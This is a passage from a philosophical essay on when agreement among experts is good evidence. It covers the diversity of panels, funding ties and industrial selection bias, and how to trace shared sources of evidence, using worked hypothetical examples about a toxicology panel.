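An experiment that Okruhlik takes from Donna Haraway's history of primatology shows why agreement cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. A researcher named Carpenter removed the dominant males from a group of rhesus monkeys to test his idea about the source of social order. He did not run a control in which he removed other members. Suppose that ten separate teams repeat his experiment and the group falls into disorder every time. Suppose also that disorder is three times as likely if dominant males keep the peace as if no particular animals do. Anyone who considers only these two possibilities and starts with even odds should multiply the odds by 3 ten times. That gives odds of 59,049 to 1, or virtual certainty, that dominant males keep the peace.

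A third hypothesis, that losing any established member upsets the group, predicts the disorder as well as the first does, so the ten experiments rule out only the second. If all three were equally likely to begin with, the probability that dominant males keep the peace is now 50%.

The ten teams' results are not independent evidence, even if the teams worked separately, because the missing control would mislead them all in the same way. One team that removed a different member of the group would add more evidence than another ten repetitions.

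### Whose position bears on the question

Longino's argument supports including people whose social position is relevant to the subject, which is a narrower policy than mixing people in general. *Why Diversity Matters* (2009), by the philosopher Kristen Intemann, concerns the US National Science Foundation, which asks grant applicants how their research will broaden the participation of under-represented groups. Intemann argues that such participation benefits knowledge as well as society.

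Members' social positions could bring an expert panel new questions, alternative hypotheses and a better weighing of risks. Someone who has cleaned machinery with a solvent might ask what it does to people who breathe it in a closed room, when the toxicologists had considered only what happens if they swallow it. She might suspect that another chemical, used by the night shift, causes the factory workers' liver disease. She might also disagree about how much evidence the panel needs before calling the solvent harmful, which depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. People whom a missed danger would harm may accept less evidence than others would.

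Intemann's later work makes it clearer that identity matters only because it affects social experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* quotes her 2011 argument for including people from "relevantly diverse social positions", whose experiences can make the scrutiny of background assumptions more rigorous. Rolin places her among the feminist standpoint empiricists, who are especially interested in positions that reflect inequalities of power and do not expect every social position to matter to every research project. The ten toxicologists come from seven countries, but perhaps none has worked on a factory floor. If so, one former factory worker might add more than members from three more countries.

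Social position matters most when a panel's question concerns the experience of a particular group. Wylie (2012) recalls in *Standpoint Matters* how feminists of the 1960s and 1970s struggled to name injustices that others had failed to recognise or had denied. One of these was what people now call sexual harassment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker has described the earlier lack of a name for it as a gap in shared concepts. A committee of men trying to measure the problem before it had a name might not have known what to count. It is much harder to see how being a woman would help someone measure a solvent's boiling point.

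Even a relevant social position does not guarantee a new perspective, as Longino and Alison Wylie both accept. Longino mentions that many of the researchers in behavioural neuroendocrinology, a field that feminists have criticised especially sharply, were women. She says that the gender of individual researchers explains almost nothing there, although gender as a difference of power in society explains a great deal. She also names a man, Richard Lewontin, among the scientists who exposed flaws in research claiming that differences between the sexes have a biological origin. A panel can also learn from people's experience without giving them a seat. Rolin notes that the social position of a researcher's informants may matter even if the researcher has never shared it, so the toxicologists could interview the factory workers.

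An equal number of men and women has no special merit on this argument. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three meanings of "diverse". A group can be spread evenly over the categories, it can match the proportions in some wider population, or it can consist of people who differ from whoever counts as the norm. They call this last kind normic diversity. The minister's panel, with its five women and five men, is as diverse as possible in the first sense. But a panel of ten women might be more likely to produce a hypothesis that a male-dominated field had overlooked, and in the normic sense it would be more diverse. (It might also have blind spots of its own.)

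Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, doubts that Longino has given an epistemic reason for diversity. On Freedman's reading, Longino counts a result as objective when a community agrees on it by its own standards. But a community that valued simplicity rather than diversity could also reach agreement, perhaps on a contradictory picture of the world, so we cannot rely on diversity to improve our knowledge. Freedman instead thinks diversity is politically valuable because it helps people understand the full range of human needs.

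This is a serious objection to one definition of objectivity, but a listener can judge a panel without it. Carpenter's experiment lacked a control however we define "objective", and a critic who pointed this out would have helped primatologists find the truth. The epistemic case for diversity depends on how likely a given mix of people is to produce such a critic.

Some invented figures illustrate how much that might help. The agreement of ten independent toxicologists could leave an undecided listener 99.98% confident in their verdict. But if there is a one-in-five chance that all ten have overlooked a serious alternative, and an oversight would make their verdict as likely to be wrong as right, the listener should be only 90% confident. Adding ten more toxicologists with the same blind spot would leave that confidence at 90%. If including a former factory worker cut the chance of an oversight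 to one in ten, it would rise to 95%.

### Assumptions that nobody has noticed

A panel that knows which difference in assumptions it needs can select for it directly. If it worries that its evidence comes only from male rats, it can invite an expert on the female liver, who may well be a man. Defenders of social diversity reasonably reply that nobody can select for an assumption that nobody has noticed yet. Okruhlik says that such biases usually come to light only when somebody proposes a rival hypothesis, and that one couldn't design a programme in advance to train individuals out of them. The best a panel can do about them is to choose people who are likely to differ, without knowing how.

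The reply justifies some variety, but it doesn't show that gender or nationality is the most useful kind. Panel members can also differ in discipline, politics and employer. Boaz Miller emphasises employer, because employers and funders may have a stake in the answer. Rolin quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who calls diversity a "blunt epistemic tool" because it is hard to tell beforehand which kind will help. A panel has limited seats, and men and women may well share the assumption that turns out to be wrong. *The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, notes that measured effects of diversity on knowledge are sometimes positive, often null and occasionally negative. It recommends first working out when to expect a benefit.

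Not everyone who disagrees with a panel's assumptions would improve it. Rolin describes Daniel Hicks's worry that sexists and racists could use Longino's demand for equal intellectual authority to claim attention and resources for their theories. Hicks proposes requiring participants to accept one another's equal standing. Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín have the opposite worry, that a community that insists on common standards may exclude critics it needs. An outsider who hears that a panel left out a dissenter should therefore ask whether the dissenter lacked competence or merely rejected something the others took for granted.

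The reply about unnoticed assumptions is also more useful for choosing a panel than for judging one that has already reported. If the members' different social positions helped, the report should contain some sign of it, such as a question that earlier panels missed or a rival explanation that this panel tested and rejected. A listener who finds such a question or test should trust the conclusion more, whatever the demographics of the person who thought of it. If there is no such sign, the mix of members hasn't visibly added anything. Still, if the question concerns a particular group, such as women or factory workers, and the panel neither included nor consulted anyone from it, the listener has reason to suspect an oversight.

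### Whether a visible mix improves discussion

Some researchers also claim that visible differences improve a group's discussion even if its members think alike. Uwe Peters reviews the evidence in *Hidden figures*. In a mock-jury experiment by the psychologist Sommers, white jurors in racially mixed juries raised more new facts about the case, made fewer errors in discussing it and identified more missing evidence than white jurors in all-white juries. In another study, people who expected to join a uniform group prepared less thoroughly than those who expected to join a mixed one. Katherine Phillips, a co-author of that study, thinks people in uniform groups expect agreement and so pay less attention to information that might cause disagreement.

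Phillips and Loyd studied a different mechanism. They arranged for someone from a group's demographic majority to disagree with the other members. People in uniform groups were more averse to the disagreement than people in mixed groups. Phillips and her colleagues attribute this to people's attraction to those who resemble them. We expect such people to agree with us and want to stay on good terms with them, so we may trust them more than they deserve and keep quiet about our doubts. Members of a mixed group have less goodwill to lose by disagreeing.

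These results make it plausible that a mixed panel will examine the evidence more carefully. But they are about how people discussed a question, and a jury that raises more facts may still reach the wrong verdict. The participants also weren't experts in the subject they discussed. Experts who have studied a subject for decades might argue freely with colleagues whatever their background.

Daniel Steel and his co-authors accept these benefits but suggest that they may depend on an injustice. If members of a mixed group expect new information from one another because they treat race or sex as a sign of what people know, they are stereotyping. This might improve their discussion and still be unfair to the people they stereotype.

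Peters finds the support for this weak. He distinguishes neutral stereotyping, which only treats a visible feature as a sign that someone may hold different beliefs, from loaded stereotyping, which also judges that person unfairly. Loaded stereotypes may well ruin the benefit. Peters cites a study of 97 teams by van Dijk and colleagues, in which people expected women to be better at emotional tasks than at mathematics, and men the reverse. When members misjudged one another's competence, the supposed experts had too much influence and the team did worse.

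Peters also disputes Phillips and a colleague's claim that members must classify particular people as similar to or different from themselves before any benefit can arise. They may need to know only that the group is mixed. The traders in Levine's mixed markets were in that position. For differences that are hard to see, such as religion, politics or sexual orientation, Peters concludes that members of one common kind of scientific group may do better if they know that such differences exist but not who has them. He allows that other considerations may outweigh this.

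On a real panel, rank may matter as much as expectations. In *How Diversity Matters in the US Science and Engineering Workforce*, Smith-Doerr, Alegria and Sacco review the research on scientific teams and argue that mixed teams do better only if every member can contribute ideas and the others consider them. In one study they describe, Smith-Doerr, Sacco and another colleague analysed 72 laboratory presentations, half by men and half by women. The young women showed signs of a crisis of confidence 45 times, against 7 for the young men, and senior scientists were much more likely to interrupt the women. A junior panellist's unusual hypothesis won't help the panel if senior members don't let her explain it.

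### Private verdicts before the meeting

Discussion can make each member of a panel more accurate while making their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose three toxicologists, each right 70% of the time, first judge solvents separately. They then meet, exchange reasons and settle on a common verdict, which is right 80% of the time. That is better than a majority vote on their private verdicts, which would have been right 78% of the time. But the three final verdicts count as only one opinion. A listener who took them for three independent opinions, each 80% reliable, would be 98% confident instead of 80%.

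Private verdicts also show which cases are doubtful, and a joint statement hides this. The figures below assume that the toxicologists' private verdicts are independent.

| What the listener sees | How often it happens | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Private verdicts, all three agree | 37% | 93% |
| Private verdicts, two against one | 63% | 70% |
| Verdicts after discussion, all three agree | 100% | 80% |

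Before panel members meet or hear one another's views, each should therefore privately write down a verdict, their confidence in it, their main reasons, and any other explanation the panel should consider. The chair can circulate these notes without names. After the discussion, each member records a second verdict in private, and the panel publishes both sets.

The first set of answers protects the panel from an information cascade, and the second benefits from what members have taught one another. If a member changes her mind, her reasons show whether she found a mistake or merely gave in. Asking for alternative explanations in writing lets a junior member present her idea before anybody can interrupt her. If the explanations are unsigned, members can know that the panel is mixed without knowing who wrote what.

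The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a related reason for keeping experts apart for a while. According to Rolin, he argues that limiting how much information scientists share can stop them from discarding a theory too quickly, although they must eventually share enough to converge on one. A panel that begins with a chairman's summary of the consensus may never hear the alternatives its more unusual members could have offered.

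Having members write down their views won't by itself correct an error they already share. But if a panel publishes only a joint statement, an outsider can ask whether its members recorded their views beforehand and how much those views differed. If they recorded nothing, it is safest to treat the statement as a single, well-discussed opinion.

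## Check who pays the experts and what they stand to gain

Experts who write down their verdicts before hearing one another's may still depend on the same source of money. If the company that makes the ministry's solvent paid for the research of all ten toxicologists, it could have influenced every verdict even if they had never met. Boaz Miller, who counts funding ties as a form of social diversity, argues that an outsider should ask about them even when the evidence looks good.

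### Knowledge as the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller asks when someone who cannot check a claim may infer it from expert agreement. He compares this to inferring that there is an unseen mouse in the kitchen because a mouse best explains the squeaking, the chewed cheese and the hole under the cupboard. Similarly, an outsider may trust a consensus when the best explanation of it is that the experts know the answer.

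Experts can agree without shared knowledge. They may be right by luck, a common prejudice may have misled them, or different biases may have led them to the same mistake. They may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller takes an example from Beatty's research on a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report about atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it concealed major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. These motives did not involve payment, so a list of the geneticists' funders would not have revealed them.

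Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

- The experts share standards, which means that they use the main terms in the same sense and accept the same kinds of evidence.
- The consensus rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree.
- The group is socially diverse.

Each condition is a matter of degree. If a consensus fails all three, the claim may still be true, and the experts may have excellent reasons for it, but their agreement alone gives an outsider no further reason to believe it.

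To share standards, experts must agree on more than words. Miller gives the example of the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. On one analysis, it left terms such as "family planning" open to several readings, so that people could act as if they agreed. The ten toxicologists would have the same problem if some took "liver damage" to mean a temporary change in a blood test and others a lasting injury.

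Common standards can also protect an assumption from criticism, which worries Longino. Miller tries to keep the requirement for common standards small. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world all use the same mathematics, and he thinks this is enough for them to agree on the theory's empirical content.

### When different biases agree

Miller draws his other two conditions from a dispute between the philosophers Aviezer Tucker and Miriam Solomon. Tucker trusts a consensus if it is large, uncoerced and "uniquely heterogeneous". Soviet biologists were coerced into endorsing Lysenko's theory of adaptation, since those who refused risked the Gulag. A group is uniquely heterogeneous when its members share no other property, such as an interest or an ideology, that could explain their agreement. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the members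 of a test group have nothing in common except the treatment, the treatment probably caused the effect.

The group has to be large because a small one may agree by accident. According to Vridar's blog post on Tucker's conditions, *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), small groups can never be varied enough to rule out hidden biases. Tucker's test therefore suits a whole research community better than a panel of ten.

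Solomon thinks that even a large and varied group can agree by accident. Scientists choose theories partly because of evidence and partly because of ideology, pride or a taste for simplicity, and these influences sometimes happen to favour the same theory even though a rival has successes of its own. Solomon (2001) also argues in *Consensus in Science* that science has often progressed without consensus, and that consensus therefore has no special status as a sign of truth.

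Tucker replies that many biases are unlikely to coincide. Suppose several groups each have a separate bias, equally likely to push them towards either answer to a yes-or-no question. All the biases push the same way one time in four with three groups, but only one time in 512 with ten. So Tucker has a good point about large numbers of separate biases, but a handful may well coincide.

Miller agrees with Solomon and uses stomach ulcers as an example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, the scientific consensus was that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, although a few researchers blamed bacteria. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. He and his collaborator Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

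Miller identifies several independent reasons why the mistake lasted:

- A prominent scientist, Palmer, had published an influential paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status.
- Accepted physiology implied that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in.
- Drug companies sold patented antacids that patients had to keep taking, whereas one course of antibiotics would have cured them.

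But Palmer's paper and the belief about acid could influence anyone in the field, so Tucker might answer that ulcer researchers were never heterogeneous in his sense. The role of money is also uncertain. Miller notes that Paul Thagard attributes the episode to the bacterial theory's lack of explanatory coherence before the mid-1980s, while Kevin Zollman attributes it to extreme views combined with rapid sharing of information. Miller complains that both leave out commercial interests and status without saying why.

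Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, offers another example. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about fundamental doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and he thinks this accidental agreement earns their view no credit. (Some of these religions also have traditions in common, so their agreement may not be wholly accidental.)

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a consensus. Tucker requires complete agreement, which biases will rarely produce. Miller accepts very wide agreement, such as the agreement that HIV causes AIDS. He imagines 100 people who are each 95% likely to accept a claim. The chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. So influences that almost never produce unanimity can easily produce what most people would call a consensus.

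Miller concludes that Tucker's test of whether a group is varied is a proxy for whether its evidence is varied. Varied groups tend to use different evidence. Epidemiologists study human populations while toxicologists study animals, and nineteenth-century French physicists preferred abstract mathematics while the English preferred mechanical models. But different groups sometimes rely on the same evidence, so Miller says the proxy is "not good enough" and asks directly whether the evidence is varied.

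### The passive-smoking consensus

Miller still keeps social diversity because of a thought experiment. In it, scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no significant correlation, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in open air. The studies do not seem to share any doubtful assumption. It then emerges that tobacco companies supported all of them, directly or indirectly.

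The companies may have given leading researchers incentives to produce favourable evidence, which then convinced everyone else, so knowledge is no longer the best explanation of this consensus. Miller infers that, besides resting on varied evidence, the consensus should include researchers from the public and private sectors, researchers with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers.

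Invented figures can show how much the discovery matters. Suppose four kinds of study each give the right answer 75% of the time, and all four find passive smoking harmless. A listener who started at even odds and thought the studies were independent should be 99% confident that it is harmless. But the companies might have secured the same four findings even if it were harmful.

| Chance that the funder would have secured the findings anyway | Probability that passive smoking is harmless |
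|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 57% |

More studies with the same funder would barely help. At a 10% chance, even an unlimited number could not raise the listener's confidence above about 91%.

The thought experiment is persuasive about money, but it only supports diversity in funding, sector and habits. If the tobacco companies had paid equal numbers of men and women from thirty countries, the consensus would be just as suspect. Ten men of one nationality with no tobacco money would be more convincing. Miller does argue for demographic diversity elsewhere. He expects people's gender to influence their views on gender, so he wants both men and women in any consensus on that subject. He also argues that stereotypes can mislead scientists in fields that seem unrelated to gender, and cites Wagner's claim that gendered language hid some implications of a mathematical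 result, the "stable marriage" theorem. The tobacco case doesn't support these separate arguments.

It is also doubtful that the case separates social diversity from varied evidence. If one company could distort all the studies, they were not separate lines of evidence, because their funder was a shared source of error, just as a contaminated batch of rat feed would have been. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga therefore thinks strict assessment can replace social diversity. As Miller summarises his view, a group should include all the available evidence, judge it by several relevant criteria, and limit how freely members can interpret it. Stegenga grants that diverse groups tend to do some of this better, but denies that diversity is necessary in principle.

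Research on industry funding gives each side some support. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) cites meta-analyses which found that industry-sponsored studies were significantly more likely to favour their sponsors, even though the methods of these studies were at least as good as those of independent ones. Someone who checked only the standard marks of quality would have missed the bias, as Miller would predict. But a stricter assessor could look for some of the possible causes, such as comparing a drug with an unsuitable dose of its rival or leaving negative results unpublished.

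In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller's best answer to this objection grants that the evidence may only have seemed to agree. He argues that social diversity, or awareness that it is lacking, is still necessary for discovering that the evidence is weaker than it seems. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since a leaked document or a careful reanalysis could also expose the problem. But people are more likely to look for such a document once they know that one industry paid for all the research, and researchers without ties to that industry are more likely to do the reanalysis. An outsider who cannot judge the studies can often still find out who funded them.

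### The comparison with randomised trials

Miller also wants diversity to protect against influences that nobody has thought of. He compares it to a randomised clinical trial, in which researchers control for both known factors, such as age and sex, and unknown ones.

Balancing an expert panel by sex protects against bias less than randomising a trial does. If researchers toss a coin to decide which patients receive a drug, the two groups will be alike on average in every respect, even in genes that nobody has discovered. Any large difference in how the patients fare is then probably due to the drug. An organiser who picks five men and five women balances the panel only by sex and whatever is associated with it. Suppose that 60% of toxicologists receive money from solvent makers, and that this is equally common among men and women. The balanced panel will have six such members on average,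 the same as a panel of ten men.

Drawing the panel by lot wouldn't remove the influence either. The expected number would still be six, because a random sample resembles its field, biases included. Unlike a trial, a panel also has no control group of experts whom the influence cannot reach. The nearest parallel to a trial would be a lottery that decided which researchers received a company's money, so that the company's preferences no longer determined whose work it supported.

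Miller's comparison contains a weaker point that seems right, which is that the more ways members differ, the less likely it is that an unknown influence has reached all of them. If a misleading textbook is popular in only one country, members from seven countries are unlikely to have all learnt from it. But this works only when the unknown influence happens to vary with one of the differences the organiser chose.

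### Funders who choose researchers already on their side

A funder can skew expert opinion even without changing anyone's mind, by choosing researchers who already hold a convenient view. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so it seemed plausible that drugs to suppress the irregularity would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs might be dangerous. His group judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured only whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks rather than years.

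Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers held a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Measuring heartbeats gradually became the standard method of evaluating the drugs, even among researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By some estimates they killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

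Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth advocated the same method before and after the companies started paying him. He could truthfully have said that the money had not changed his views.

A funder can skew the evidence by choosing whom to pay, even if every expert is honest. Suppose a solvent is harmful, and 20 toxicologists are studying it. Ten use a slow test that detects the harm 80% of the time, and ten use a quick test that detects it 30% of the time. If each does one study, 11 of the 20 studies (55%) should find harm. If the manufacturer pays the users of the quick test to do five studies each, only 23 of the 60 studies (38%) should find harm. If a ministry then picks a ten-member panel in proportion to how much each toxicologist has published, about eight members will be users of the quick test.

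Holman and Bruner built a computer model of this process in which 20 simulated researchers compare two options, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. The researchers use different methods, and some methods make the worse option look more successful than it is. They share results, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and run more experiments on whichever option they think is better. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. An industrial funder pays for additional experiments by researchers whose methods favor the worse option.

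Even modest industry funding made the research community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums made it less likely still. Public money didn't necessarily help, because an agency that funded the most productive researchers mostly rewarded those whom industry had already made productive. Results improved when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging productivity.

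In this model, industry could distort the outcome only if researchers' methods differed from the start, because otherwise it had no reason to favour one researcher over another. Agreement is usually more informative when methods vary, but that variety also gives a funder with a stake in the answer more researchers to choose from.

The industrial funder in this model unrealistically knows from the start which researchers have convenient methods. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto replaced it with one that has to learn from each researcher's results. In their simulations of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, industry could still pull the scientists towards the wrong answer, and this was easier when their methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random seemed to counteract the bias, but with both funders active, the scientists took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes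 never did. These simplified models can show only that selection could have such effects. The heart-drug case is better evidence that this has happened.

### How to check a panel

An outsider can begin by listing each member's employer and main funders. To measure how concentrated the funding is, take each funder's share of the panel, square it, and add up the squares:

concentration = (first funder's share)² + (second funder's share)² + …

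The result is 1 if a single funder supports every expert, and 0.1 if ten experts have ten different funders. It equals the probability that two experts picked at random have the same funder, if the same expert can be picked twice. If an expert has two main funders, each can count as half.

Suppose the ministry's ten toxicologists work at ten different universities. The solvent's manufacturer is the main funder of six, a trade association funds two, and a public research council funds the other two. A rival panel has ten Danish men who work for four employers. A research council funds three of them, a trade union two and a hospital charity two, while an insurer, the manufacturer and a university fund one each.

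| Concentration by | Ministry's panel | Danish panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Sex | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Employer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Main funder | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The ministry's panel looks much more diverse than the Danish one except in the last row, which shows the concentration of funding. Dividing 1 by the concentration gives the number of equally large funders that would produce it, about 2.3 for the ministry's panel and 5 for the Danish one. If the trade association gets all its money from the manufacturer, the two should count as one funder. The concentration on the ministry's panel then rises to 0.68, equivalent to about 1.5 funders.

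These figures help compare panels, but they don't give an effective number of experts, because two toxicologists with the same funder may do entirely separate work and two with different funders may rely on the same rat study.

The calculation also ignores what each funder wants. If ten rival solvent makers each funded one expert, the concentration would be only 0.1, but all ten companies would gain from a verdict of "harmless". It is therefore worth sorting the funders by the answer that would suit them. On the ministry's panel, eight members have funders who would prefer "harmless". On the Danish panel, two do (those with money from the manufacturer and the insurer), while the trade union might prefer "harmful" because it could help its members claim compensation. If the Danes agree, their funders' interests are a poor explanation. (The same sorting applies to research on AI risk, where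 funders may have a stake in either answer.)

Interests are not always obvious. For example, a manufacturer might welcome a warning about its old solvent if it has a patented replacement ready to sell. Miller and Pinto observe in *Epistemic Equality* that the rich and powerful can get views that suit them accepted, so an outsider should look hardest at interests with a lot of money behind them.

Experts with industry money may lean one way, as men and women sometimes do, so a verdict against the funder's interest can count for more. Suppose toxicologists with industry money call 50% of harmful solvents harmful, but only 10% of harmless ones. If half of all solvents are harmful, they are right 70% of the time, like the toxicologists in earlier examples. But a warning from one of them multiplies the odds of harm by 5, which raises an undecided listener's confidence that the solvent is harmful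 from 50% to 83%. An all-clear makes the listener only 64% confident that it is harmless. The ministry's panel concluded that the solvent damages the liver. Unless the manufacturer had some hidden reason to want that answer, its money makes the panel's warning more convincing.

Comparing what panel members said before and after their funding began can show whether the money might have changed their views. But a funder may also choose people for the views they already hold, so consistent views don't rule out selection. It is more useful to know whom the funder turned down or dropped, and whether the methods of the people it supports tend to give more favourable results than other methods. One should also ask who chose the panel and on what grounds, since organisers who look for the most published experts may unknowingly repeat a funder's choices.

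### What disclosure forms leave out

Many journals and panels ask experts to declare their financial interests. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who argue that such disclosures are seriously flawed. Even complete and honest forms would have missed most of what went wrong with the heart drugs.

A form on which researchers list their payments cannot show that a company chose them because of their views. It also gives no information about researchers who were never paid. Some cardiologists without industry money had adopted the method that the companies favoured, and their forms would have listed no industry payments. Readers might have learned more from Winkle's cancelled contracts than from Morganroth's current ones, but a form that covers only current funding would omit the cancelled ones. Many of the industry-funded researchers also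 held grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which readers might easily have taken as a sign of independence.

Experts can also gain things other than money. The geneticists of 1956 wanted to protect their authority, and a toxicologist who has spent twenty years on a test won't want to hear that it doesn't work. Colleagues often know about such commitments, and outsiders can find some of them by reading what an expert has defended in print.

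Finally, a member's form covers the member's own income, but not who funded the studies the panel reviewed. Ten toxicologists with no ties to industry may base their verdict on three experiments that the manufacturer paid for. Those studies usually name their sponsors, so one should add the sponsors to the list of funders before calculating the concentration.

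## Trace evidence, methods and reasoning to their sources

A list of sponsors shows who paid for the studies behind a verdict, but not how many experts relied on each study. Applying Miller's condition of varied evidence requires knowing this.

People seldom ask unprompted where evidence, methods and reasoning come from. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, describes an experiment in which 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social-media posts. The posters either disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed on the basis of shared sources. Almost all the participants moved their beliefs towards a consensus, and most were insensitive to whether it had formed independently, though some found independent agreement more persuasive.

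Social-media posts are very different from expert reports, but other research supports the same conclusion. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, review studies in which lay people failed to see that sources who share evidence partly repeat one another. People seem to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. This would explain the minister's mistake. He noticed that the toxicologists had different backgrounds but never asked whether they had read the same studies.

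### Four steps

An outsider can do the tracing on paper, for a solvent or for a claim about AI risk:

1. Write down the claim exactly.
2. Ask each expert what would change his or her mind.
3. Record the dataset, the method and the argument behind each verdict, and follow each back to where it began.
4. Imagine that each source in turn has failed, and merge the experts who would all be wrong.

The exact wording matters because "the solvent damages the liver" could refer to a dose no worker receives or to the air in an ordinary factory. The ministry might write that people who breathe the solvent for ten years, at the level found in factories, are more likely to develop lasting liver damage. A study that fed rats large doses for a few weeks is relevant to this claim only if small doses over many years have a similar effect.

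Asking experts what would change their minds distinguishes the evidence that persuaded them from the evidence they only cite. A toxicologist who cites forty papers on a solvent may admit that she would abandon her conclusion if one of them proved wrong. If she can think of nothing that would change her mind, she would probably have called the solvent harmful whatever the evidence, so her verdict is hardly evidence of harm.

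Suppose the ten toxicologists give the following answers. (A cohort is a group of people whose health researchers follow over time.)

| Toxicologist | Dataset | Method | Argument | Line of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factory's health records | Blood tests | Exposed workers do worse than office staff | Worker cohort |
| 2 | Same factory records | Hospital diagnoses | Same comparison | Worker cohort |
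| 3 | Same factory records | Blood tests | Same comparison | Worker cohort |
| 4 | Review article that relies on the factory records | Reading the review | The reviewers are competent | Worker cohort |
| 5 | Official exposure limit that relies on the factory records | Reading the regulator's report | The regulator is cautious | Worker cohort |
| 6 | Rat studies from one laboratory | Liver tissue under a microscope | Human livers react like rat livers | Animal studies |
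| 7 | Same rat studies | Blood tests on the rats | Same comparison with humans | Animal studies |
| 8 | Same rat studies | Reanalysis of the published figures | Same comparison with humans | Animal studies |
| 9 | Structure of the solvent molecule | Comparison with a known liver poison | The body turns both into the same toxic product | Chemical argument |
| 10 | Structure of the solvent molecule | Computer prediction of breakdown products | Same toxic product | Chemical argument |

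Toxicologists 4 and 5 are the easiest to miscount because one cites a review and the other an official limit, and neither mentions the factory, though both documents are based on its records. If the factory's exposure measurements were so wrong that the workers recorded as exposed had breathed no more solvent than the office staff, the first five opinions would all lose their support. Contaminated feed in the rat laboratory would undermine the next three. If the body doesn't produce the toxic product, the last two are mistaken. So the ten opinions rest on only three lines of evidence.

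Suppose that each source points the right way 75% of the time, and that each toxicologist separately has a 90% chance of reading it correctly. A single toxicologist is then right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples. If five toxicologists read the same factory records and agree, they have almost certainly read them correctly. But their conclusion cannot be more reliable than the records, so their agreement makes an undecided listener only 75% confident.

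Suppose the ministry had first appointed eight men and two women, then replaced three of the men with women who relied on the same sources. This would balance the panel by sex without changing its evidence.

| Panel | Lines of evidence | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight men and two women | 3 | 26 | 96% | 74% |
| Five men and five women, same sources | 3 | 26 | 96% | 74% |
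| An eleventh member who rereads the factory records | 3 | 26 | 96% | 74% |
| An eleventh member with a second worker cohort | 4 | 61 | 98% | 87% |
| Ten fully independent toxicologists | 10 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The eleventh member with a second cohort helps by bringing new data, regardless of that person's age, sex or nationality. The table also shows that if the factory records turn out to be worthless, five of the ten original verdicts lose their support at once, and an undecided listener's confidence falls from 96% to about 90%.

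### Agreement that one could have predicted

The fourth step follows from Barnett's account of dependence. On this account, an opinion adds nothing if the judge could have predicted it with certainty from what he already knew. A judge who has seen the factory records and knows that toxicologist 5 always follows the official limit can predict her verdict.

Some of Barnett's cases show why a listener should trace sources and not just look for copying between pairs of people. In one, Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. She may well be the most reliable of the four, and nobody could predict her answer from any one friend's answer. But anyone who already knows all three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a review article that counts published verdicts, however accurate it is, adds nothing for a reader who already knows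 those verdicts.

Occasional disagreements don't show that two experts have separate sources. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die and copies a classmate's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, the student adds no information for anyone who already knows the classmate's answer.

Toxicologist 10 may have accepted the chemical argument because toxicologist 9 persuaded him. His agreement still adds some support if he would have been less likely to accept a bad argument, as with a colleague who checks a report. In that case, counting their two opinions as one would understate the support.

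### An overlap score

On a large panel it helps to have a quick way of spotting pairs of experts who share a lot. One can list each expert's sources and calculate:

overlap score = number of sources on both lists ÷ number of different sources on the two lists together

The score runs from 0 for experts who share no sources to 1 for experts who share all of them. Toxicologist 1 relies on the factory's health records, its exposure records, the comparison with office staff, and blood tests. Toxicologist 2 relies on the first three of these and on hospital diagnoses. They share three of their five sources, so their score is 0.6. Toxicologist 9 relies on the molecule's structure, the known effects of the liver poison, and the argument that the body turns both into the same product. He and toxicologist 1 share none of their seven sources, so their score is 0.

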